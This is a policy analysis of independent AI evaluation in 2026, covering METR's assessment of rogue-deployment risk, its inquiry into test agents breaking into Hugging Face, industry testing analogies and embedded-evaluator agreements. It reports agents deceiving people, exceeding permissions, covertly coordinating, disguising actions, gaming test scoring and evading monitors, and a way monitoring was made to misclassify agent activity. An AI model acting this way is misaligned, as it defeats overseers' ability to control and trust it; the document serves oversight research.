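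In early 2026 METR assessed four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of a single model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR used this to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

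METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.
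- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done anything extreme to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once, however, if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

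The companies could decide what METR disclosed of their non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to get company approval before publishing a report.

METR acknowledges what it gave up in exchange. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn that monitoring was uneven but not which company's was worst.

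The public still got an outside judgement about unreleased American models, based on confidential evidence. CAISI's published list contains nothing similar. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### A private inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

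Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, because the test included software flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. They then looked for ways to cheat. The test failure contributed to a system failure, and an investigator who looked only at the model or only at the test would have missed part of the explanation.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days, but after they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. By the end they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read that much, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". At least 96 of the records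 contained actions that an agent had disguised. These were small trials, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which a regulator would probably have examined first. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Agents' earlier use of message boards during training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were excluded too.

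OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It let METR publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. None of this gives much reason to doubt the account of the attack, which doesn't flatter OpenAI, but the company under investigation did decide which questions an outsider could answer. The Decoder reports that, shortly before the inquiry began, METR had urged companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

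### Who examines effects on society

METR, Epoch and Artificial Analysis mainly test what models can do. Other third parties study bias, privacy and unequal performance, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares their work with what developers report. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly from third parties. They scored each for detail on seven topics, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a result explained well enough to interpret. The average score was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties.

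That gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. A developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for each topic, and evidently didn't mark them down for topics they left out, since a study of bias alone could not have averaged close to 2.64 with zeros on the other six. The scores also measure how fully tests were reported, not how good they were. Still, developers' reports on bias and environmental impact have become less detailed over time, so the scoring method doesn't fully explain the shortage. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest.

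Some facts can come only from developers. An outsider can test whether a model gives worse answers to one group of people, but can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned this labour, and third parties added almost nothing. One company interviewee said developers often test for social effects only when the results help to sell the product or matter to the business, or when regulators insist.

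Third parties also choose which models to test, and they mostly choose popular American and Chinese ones. A public agency could test a little-known model because a vulnerable group depends on it, but an academic has less to gain from doing so.

### Contributing to a test and controlling it

Not every organisation that takes part in testing could do it alone. Adan and colleagues examined this in twelve African evaluation projects and in three international exercises in which government AI institutes tested models together. Their framework, PAAI, covers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power has two parts: design (deciding what to test and how) and infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and models the test needs). Access concerns the terms on which others lend these resources, and adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits local conditions. Independence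 is the ability to choose, run, publish and continue the work without anyone's permission.

In four of the twelve projects, Africans supplied data, language skills or some of the tasks while outsiders controlled the rest, or outsiders used African material without African colleagues. In five, Africans led the design but lacked the infrastructure. AfroBench, for example, covered 64 African languages but relied on free credits from two providers. In the other three, Africans controlled both the design and the infrastructure, at least in part. Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant, and a South African team studied how well models detect sentiment, using its own hardware, some rented computing and volunteers.

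Controlling only a test's design never gave more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence. But running a test didn't always require expensive equipment. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries used a single consumer graphics card, yet the African hospitals had no part in the design or analysis.

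In each of the three international exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya has no documented model runs in any of them, and neither does Canada, a richer country, although the records don't show whether either wanted a different role. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could judge answers in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes in charge.

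Adan and colleagues plan to apply the framework to evaluators in rich countries. METR would probably fall into the middle group. It designs its own tests and writes its own conclusions, but AI companies supply the unreleased models and can take them away.

### The Oxford criteria

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares four ways to develop a test. A public body can develop it alone, work with contractors, or fund a third party, or the AI company can develop it. The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing between these options but numbers only eight.

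| About the risk | About the method |
|---|---|
| How rare is the necessary expertise? | How much access to the model does the work need? |
| Does the work need classified information? | How much will it cost? |
| How soon could the harm occur? | How specialised are the technical skills? |
| How important is it that the developer of the test has no reason to play down the risk? | How easily can others check that the test works? |

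The memo's first criterion is the ability to develop a test. Among the bodies that can, it favours the one that can work fastest and is independent enough for the risk involved. If that body has a conflict of interest, others must be able to verify its work.

Thurnherr and colleagues assign public bodies the job of testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because that may need classified information and deep access to the model. Studying whether a model helps novices use unclassified biology takes expertise but no classified information, so they propose that public bodies fund several third parties to do it, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They propose the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

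They don't discuss discharge summaries, but their criteria give a fairly clear result. The test needs clinicians, realistic records and the product itself, but not classified information or access to the model's inner workings. A university hospital or specialist firm could develop it. The supplier has an interest in the result, so it should not develop the test unchecked. The criteria aren't weighted, however, so people who disagree about the size of a risk could assign the same test to different bodies.

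### What third parties can replace

A public agency does several jobs at once, and third parties are much closer to replacing some of them than others.

| Function | Do third parties supply it now? | Could they? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Yes | Already do |
| A common method | Partly | Yes, if testers agree on one |
| Continuity | Partly | Yes, with lasting funds and access |
| Coverage of ordinary uses | Very little | Yes, if someone pays |
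| Classified knowledge | Hardly at all | Only with government clearance, and not for the most secret material |
| Power to compel access | No | Not without a law, except through buyers' contracts |
| Power to act on results | No official power | Not without a law |

A public agency's skill in testing is the easiest thing for third-party evaluators to replace, and the two groups already use each other's tools. At least one government unit uses METR's software to run large numbers of tests, and Epoch runs its own tests on Inspect, a free tool from UK AISI.

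Each organisation tests models by a common method, but the organisations don't share one. Artificial Analysis can compare 50 models fairly because it runs them all itself. If a buyer compares its score for one model with Epoch's score for another, the difference may come from the test set-ups rather than the models. Testers could agree on settings without a law, although each has some reason to prefer its own.

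Continuity is hard even for a well-funded firm. Between versions 4.1.1 and 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis dropped five of the nine tests and changed the version of the other four. It had good reason to, because old tests become too easy, but scores from the two versions can't be compared. UK AISI has also had to build harder hacking tests since 2023. A tester can keep a long record by running old and new tests side by side for a while, but this costs more. All twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources, and CAISI's changes of director suggest that public status doesn't guarantee stability either.

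The largest gap that third parties could fill without new powers is in measuring how AI systems perform in ordinary uses. They would need access to the product, which a customer can provide, and money. The public agencies never filled this gap either.

Private evaluators can't buy classified knowledge. Some of their staff can get security clearance, but Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale classified work difficult in the private sector and impossible for the most sensitive material. They add that much testing for biological risks doesn't require classified information. So a private evaluator can measure whether a model helps with laboratory problems, but may not know which of those problems matter most to an actual weapons programme.

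Third parties cannot force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. CAISI and UK AISI cannot either, and rely on influence instead. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on behalf of third parties. Large customers could also insist on testing rights in their contracts, but only for the products they buy.

Of all the parts of a public agency's work, private evaluators are furthest from having the power to act on results. They can persuade a hospital not to buy a product or an insurer not to cover it. But hospitals and insurers can do little about a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, which is the risk METR examined. None of the four companies had a legal duty to METR to change anything after reading its report.

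## What happened when private bodies did the testing in other industries?

Private bodies have checked cars, hospitals, aircraft and medical implants for decades, sometimes alongside a public agency and sometimes in place of one. Their work has saved many lives but has also let some dangerous products through. The four cases below differ in who paid, who chose the tester and who saw the results.

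| Case | Who paid | Who chose the tester | Who saw the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash tests by the insurers' institute | Car insurers | Car insurers, who founded it | Anyone |
| US hospital accreditation | The hospital | The hospital, from a list of approved accreditors | The hospital and the government; the public learns little beyond whether the hospital passed |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, for the work delegated to it | Boeing, under the regulator's supervision | Boeing and, in part, the regulator |
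| European certification of PIP breast implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, from a list of approved certifiers | The manufacturer and the certifier; the public saw only a safety mark |

### Crash tests that insurers pay for

US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still fund it. Since 1995, it has rated new cars by crashing them. The government already did this, but its frontal test crashes the full width of a car into a barrier, which mainly tests the seat belts and airbags. IIHS crashes only part of the car's front into the barrier, which is harder on the car's structure. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, it buys the cars it crashes from dealers. A carmaker therefore can't refuse a test or supply a specially prepared car.

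By 2012 almost every new car did well in the original IIHS test, but people were still dying in well-rated cars. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only the outer edge of the car's front, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS added a "small overlap" test, in which the outer 25% of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs an ordinary frontal crash and can push the front wheel into the driver's footwell.

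The first 11 cars tested were luxury and near-luxury models. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two earned the top rating of "good" and one was "acceptable". Four were "marginal" and four were "poor", including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. Their makers had designed them for the tests that already existed.

Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after a redesign. After the redesign, the crash pushed the car's structure 6 to 45 cm less far into the space around the driver. All the redesigns reinforced this space, and some added parts that helped the car glance off the barrier. But in three cases the test dummy's risk of injury went up, because the seat belts and airbags didn't suit the new way the car moved.

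The untested side of the car improved less. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs into the barrier on the passenger's side. All seven were rated good on the driver's side, but only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). In the Toyota RAV4, the structure came 33 cm further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side, so the gap wasn't simply cheating by carmakers. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and nearly all new cars now do well on both sides.

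Drivers of cars rated good in the small overlap test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. That figure covers all frontal crashes, because small overlap crashes aren't identified in federal records. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate the effect of five IIHS tests together. For each test and year they calculate

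lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀)/(1 − E × G),

where F is the number of deaths in the relevant type of crash, E is how much lower the death rate is in cars rated good, G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share at the start. If 1,000 people died in a year, good cars had a 20% lower death rate and their share had risen from 10% to 90%, the test would have saved about 195 lives that year. Adding up the real figures for 1999 to 2024 gives 48,352 lives, about 3,600 of them from the driver-side small overlap test.

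The total number of lives saved is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The formula attributes the whole rise in good ratings to IIHS, although cars were also improving because of federal rules, government tests and new technology. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at cars with certain safety features, but they didn't adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the government's crash tests, made its own estimate of lives saved in 2024. It gave no separate number for its own crash tests or IIHS's, except for the first few years of its own programme, because it had already counted many of the same improvements under other headings. All the figures for IIHS's tests also come from IIHS itself, though the death records are the government's.

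### Why insurers want accurate results

Insurers pay for the injuries when a lenient rating steers drivers towards a car that protects people badly, and they gain nothing when an unfairly harsh rating steers drivers away from a safe one. A carmaker gains from every lenient rating of its cars. Insurers can also compare ratings with their payouts, since an affiliate of IIHS collects claims data from companies with about 85% of the US market.

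The arrangement also avoids the free-rider problem that a lone insurer would face if it published its tests. According to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*, the institute's members write 94% of US private car liability premiums and pay in proportion to their share, so few competitors can benefit from the tests without paying for them. Schumacher and colleagues put insurers' total funding at $600 million. If that covers the 26 years of their study, it comes to about $23 million a year, more than twice the AP's figure for CAISI's budget.

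Insurers' interests still differ from drivers'. The ratings are public, but detailed claims data and reports on old low-speed bumper tests go to members. Insurers can use the bumper reports to question an injury claim that seems too serious for the damage to the car. They also have little reason to measure harms they don't pay for.

IIHS's tests have supplemented the government's, never replaced them. In 2003 IIHS introduced a side test with a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV, because the government's barrier dated from the early 1980s and struck below the dummies' heads. The government's full-width frontal test and IIHS's partial frontal tests also check different things. NHTSA paid for a study of what it would take to redesign a mid-size sedan to do well in IIHS's small overlap test. A bad IIHS rating can reduce a carmaker's sales, but only the government can set a compulsory minimum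 standard.

### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A state agency can inspect them, or they can pay a private accreditor that the government has approved. In fiscal year 2015, 89% chose accreditation. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo*, associations of doctors and hospitals helped found it in 1951.

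The government used to check the accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals within 60 days. In fiscal 2015, accreditors did not report 39% of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors later found, according to HealthExec. The figure covers all hospital accreditors, so the Joint Commission's rate may have differed.

Some of those deficiencies may have arisen between the two visits, and inspectors also disagree. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the rules. The 39% leaves out anything that accreditors found and state inspectors missed. Still, timing and disagreement probably don't fully explain a gap this large. Accreditors may also have a reason to be lenient, because hospitals pay them and can switch to a competitor.

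The public knows about the gap only because the government repeated some of the inspections. The Medicare agency, CMS, later tried sending observers to watch accreditors instead. It did 30 of these observations in fiscal 2019 before putting the pilot on hold that August. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* reports that CMS now has two contractors doing this. Observation removes the delay and spares hospitals a second inspection. But accreditors who know they are being watched will probably take more care than usual, so the new figures may be less representative of ordinary inspections.

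### Boeing and PIP

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing engineers approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and FAA staff assessing the aircraft's safety didn't fully understand the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

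A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that delegation had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, nearly two in five responding employees with FAA duties reported feeling undue pressure. But the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always end badly. It was especially risky for MCAS because the software was new and the regulator knew little about it beyond what Boeing chose to explain.

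The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company it had chosen as its certifier. European law let implant makers choose and pay a certifier from an approved list. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's documents and quality procedures and announced its visits in advance. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and it hid the evidence before the visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

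In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had to make surprise visits or test products only if there were signs that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland could therefore meet its ordinary duties without opening an implant. If it had bought some from a supplier and analysed the gel, as IIHS buys and crashes cars, it would have had a good chance of catching PIP.

Announced inspections have the same weakness even without fraud. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

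### When should the tester be a public body?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who develops the checks, collects the evidence and judges it in nine auditing regimes, eight of them American. Public bodies do more of this work when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are poorly understood, companies' claims are costly to verify and the evidence is sensitive. They also do more when a few companies dominate the market, which keeps the number of audits manageable. Private laboratories test radio devices, which are numerous and fairly low-risk, and the government checks the laboratories.

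Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on such factors and averaged the results. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants got 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while radio devices and company accounts got 1.43. Advanced AI averaged between 1.7 and 2.86. At the lower end it would resemble an industry with mostly private auditing, and at the upper end it would need more public testing than nuclear cybersecurity. People would have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they could use these scores to decide who should test it.

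Stein and colleagues still recommend dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or involve sensitive information, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon. Private firms under public supervision would check companies' management and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. If the risks stay high and a few companies dominate, a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this.

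They do not analyze finished products, but their reasoning, applied to discharge-summary software, leads to much the same answer as the Oxford criteria. Outside specialists could do the testing, in this case under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry now, and acknowledge that they didn't measure which arrangement works best. Aviation has one of the most public regimes in their comparison, with about 1,800 staff at the public body, yet the 737 MAX was still certified despite its flaws. They also observe that in several industries, including aviation, public bodies delegate more auditing to private parties as the rules become standardised. That is reasonable for familiar parts of an aircraft, but MCAS was unfamiliar.

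Raji and colleagues compared 13 kinds of audit and classed ten as "third party", but found that these ten differ widely. In six of them, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as companies also do for credit ratings. Only three of the ten require public disclosure of the results. The researchers warn that an audit may be no better than the company checking itself if the company also decides what the auditor may examine and little happens afterwards.

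All ten give the auditor access to premises, records or products that outsiders don't normally see. Raji and colleagues consider the lack of such access the most serious gap in AI auditing. They also want a public register of audit results, but they report mixed evidence on disclosure. One study found that publishing inspection results improved compliance among food businesses, while another found that restaurant grades in ten places were inflated and inconsistent. Publication seems to have worked better for cars, perhaps because IIHS measures the damage to cars it has crashed rather than relying on an inspector's opinion.

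### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Outsiders can buy access to an AI product that is on sale and test it, much as IIHS buys and tests cars. Artificial Analysis does this with models, and a hospital can test software it has licensed unless the contract forbids it. An unreleased model is more like the 737 MAX during development, because outsiders can examine it only if the developer gives them access and explains what has changed. METR's work inside four companies depended on this kind of permission.

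Cars also stay the same after the test. IIHS (2026) notes that the poor rating of the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. A supplier can change a hosted AI model overnight, after which the old rating may no longer apply.

Preparing for the test does less harm with cars than with AI models. IIHS publishes its procedures, and a carmaker that adds steel to pass makes its car stronger in real crashes of that kind, even if it neglects the passenger's side. A developer that trains a model on leaked test questions may raise the model's score without otherwise improving it.

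IIHS can also check whether its tests predict deaths, using a federal census of fatal crashes. When it designs new tests, it searches the census for dangers that its current ratings miss. There is no comparably complete record of the harm that AI systems cause. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting such incidents, though they warn that voluntary reports are uneven and that some communities complain less than others. IIHS, the most successful private tester among these four cases, has relied on public data throughout, which suggests that private AI testing would also work better with a public record of failures.

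### Does AI have a counterpart to the car insurer?

AI has no insurers' institute comparable to IIHS, and many insurers are seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) reports that, since January 2026, a standard industry form has let insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Approval doesn't mean that every policy now has an exclusion, but insurers have little reason to measure AI's mistakes if they won't pay for them.

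Some insurers are instead selling cover specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several start-ups, whose policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million. It compares AI risk with cyberattacks, which insurers first excluded from ordinary policies and later covered in separate ones. If AI insurance develops the same way, today's exclusions may be the start of a market in which insurers do want accurate tests.

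AIUC, a San Francisco company, comes closest to combining the two roles. It puts an AI system through thousands of simulated attacks, certifies it and then arranges insurance, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The established insurer Beazley issues the policies. This is better than the PIP arrangement in that somebody in the deal loses money if the certificate is wrong. AIUC's incentive to be careful depends on how much of that loss it bears itself. The companies it certifies are also its customers, whereas carmakers don't fund IIHS.

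Other insurers know less about what they are covering. Testudo, another specialist, sets its terms using data on AI lawsuits, which are still scarce. Technology companies can add AI to an ordinary policy without an assessment of their AI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found only early signs of insurers examining a company's AI practices before offering cover. Car insurers, by contrast, see huge numbers of similar claims each year and can identify the exact model involved from the vehicle's identification number.

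Even in a mature market, insurers would not test everything that public agencies test. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $60 million or $60 billion.

Insurance looks more promising for products such as the discharge-summary software, where one insurer may pay for the same fault at many hospitals. To notice the fault, the insurer would need claims records that identify the AI product and version, and would probably need other insurers to pool their records with its own.

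## Who decides what an evaluator may see and publish?

Anyone can buy an AI product and test it, but only the developer can let an outsider examine an unreleased model, read its training records or question the staff who supervise it. The developer can attach conditions to that access, including limits on what the evaluator publishes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to bring outside evaluators into their offices, on different terms.

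### What each kind of access can establish

| What the evaluator can use | What it can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The product, as customers get it | How often the system errs or refuses in ordinary use | Whether a refusal reflects ignorance or a safeguard |
| The model without its safeguards | What the model can do, and so how much depends on the safeguards | Whether the model is hiding an ability |
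| The model's internals | Whether retraining or direct inspection brings out a hidden ability | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Staff, documents and live systems | Whether safeguards work in practice and staff act on warnings | Anything outside the agreed scope |

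Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 2 of 100 attempts. An evaluator who can test only the product can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answers. Testing the same model without safeguards would help show which. If it gives the instructions in 3 of 100 attempts, it mostly lacks the knowledge, and someone who gets past the safeguards gains little. If it gives them in 80 of 100, the safeguards are preventing nearly all the dangerous answers.

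Training records can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer displays. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model that found the share of cases in which its output mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. A model can also stop writing down suspicious reasoning, or learn to phrase it innocently, while still acting on it. Someone who tests only the final version can't tell whether the behaviour has gone or has just become harder to see.

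Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time. But the argument is hard to dispute, because the agents attacked during an internal test.

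Some faults are visible only in a company's live systems. During a trial inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR's researcher found that changing one setting made the monitoring software misclassify the activity of Anthropic's own AI agents, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators combine live systems, staff interviews and documents so they can check each against the others.

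The deepest access isn't always the most useful. For example, examining a model's internals would not reveal that a hospital's pharmacy list was out of date. Discussing the new arrangements, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

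### AEF-1, a minimum standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Adan and colleagues summarise most of them, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the clauses on control and conflicts of interest:

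- The evaluator has enough technical access. At a minimum it can ask the model open-ended questions of its own, and ideally it can examine the internals.
- It has enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. Without this it can't follow up a surprising result.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- It explains its methods, so that readers can judge them.
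- The company that supplies the system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest.

The checklist applies to one evaluation at a time, so readers can see the conditions behind a particular result. But it assumes the evaluator already has access. Adan and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover whether an evaluator could obtain access on its own terms and keep it.

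Bak-Coleman finds gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules. The checklist question covers only people who work on the evaluation and "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Evaluators can truthfully answer no if a team member left the company last month or has a job offer from it. In autumn 2026, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and the checklist answer was still no. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily do the same.

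AEF-1 also forbids the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't forbid control by that company's competitors, and the evaluator only has to disclose their ownership stakes. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman doesn't know whether Anthropic still holds the stake, and the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

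Even with a better form, an evaluator that meets every condition on the list can still soften a report because the company decides whether to invite it back next year.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. But the early adopters the Forum has named so far are all founding members (Transluce, METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio).

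In September 2026, after several AI companies' leaders had called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on how to make them credible. The Forum asks for several evaluators at each company, with access equal to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments. Under its proposal, companies could redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The Forum also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

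### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The team has company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

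A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Transluce and Apollo have described their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
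|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Whether models undermine the controls on themselves or their successors |
| Size or length | Six people, with no fixed end | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | A handful of models and selected records | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
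| What it can say about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | What it asked for and didn't get, and how this affected its conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

OpenAI's agreements are narrower than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to outside evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to that of employees. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when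 nobody was forcing it to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

The most important restriction on Transluce is probably that it can't publish any results about unreleased models, though it will have access to at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. In effect, this gives OpenAI a veto over those results. Outsiders can test released models themselves, but they have no other way to get findings about internal ones, such as the models that attacked Hugging Face.

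Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives don't settle. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees. But it oversees OpenAI from within, so it is a weaker check than a regulator or court would be.

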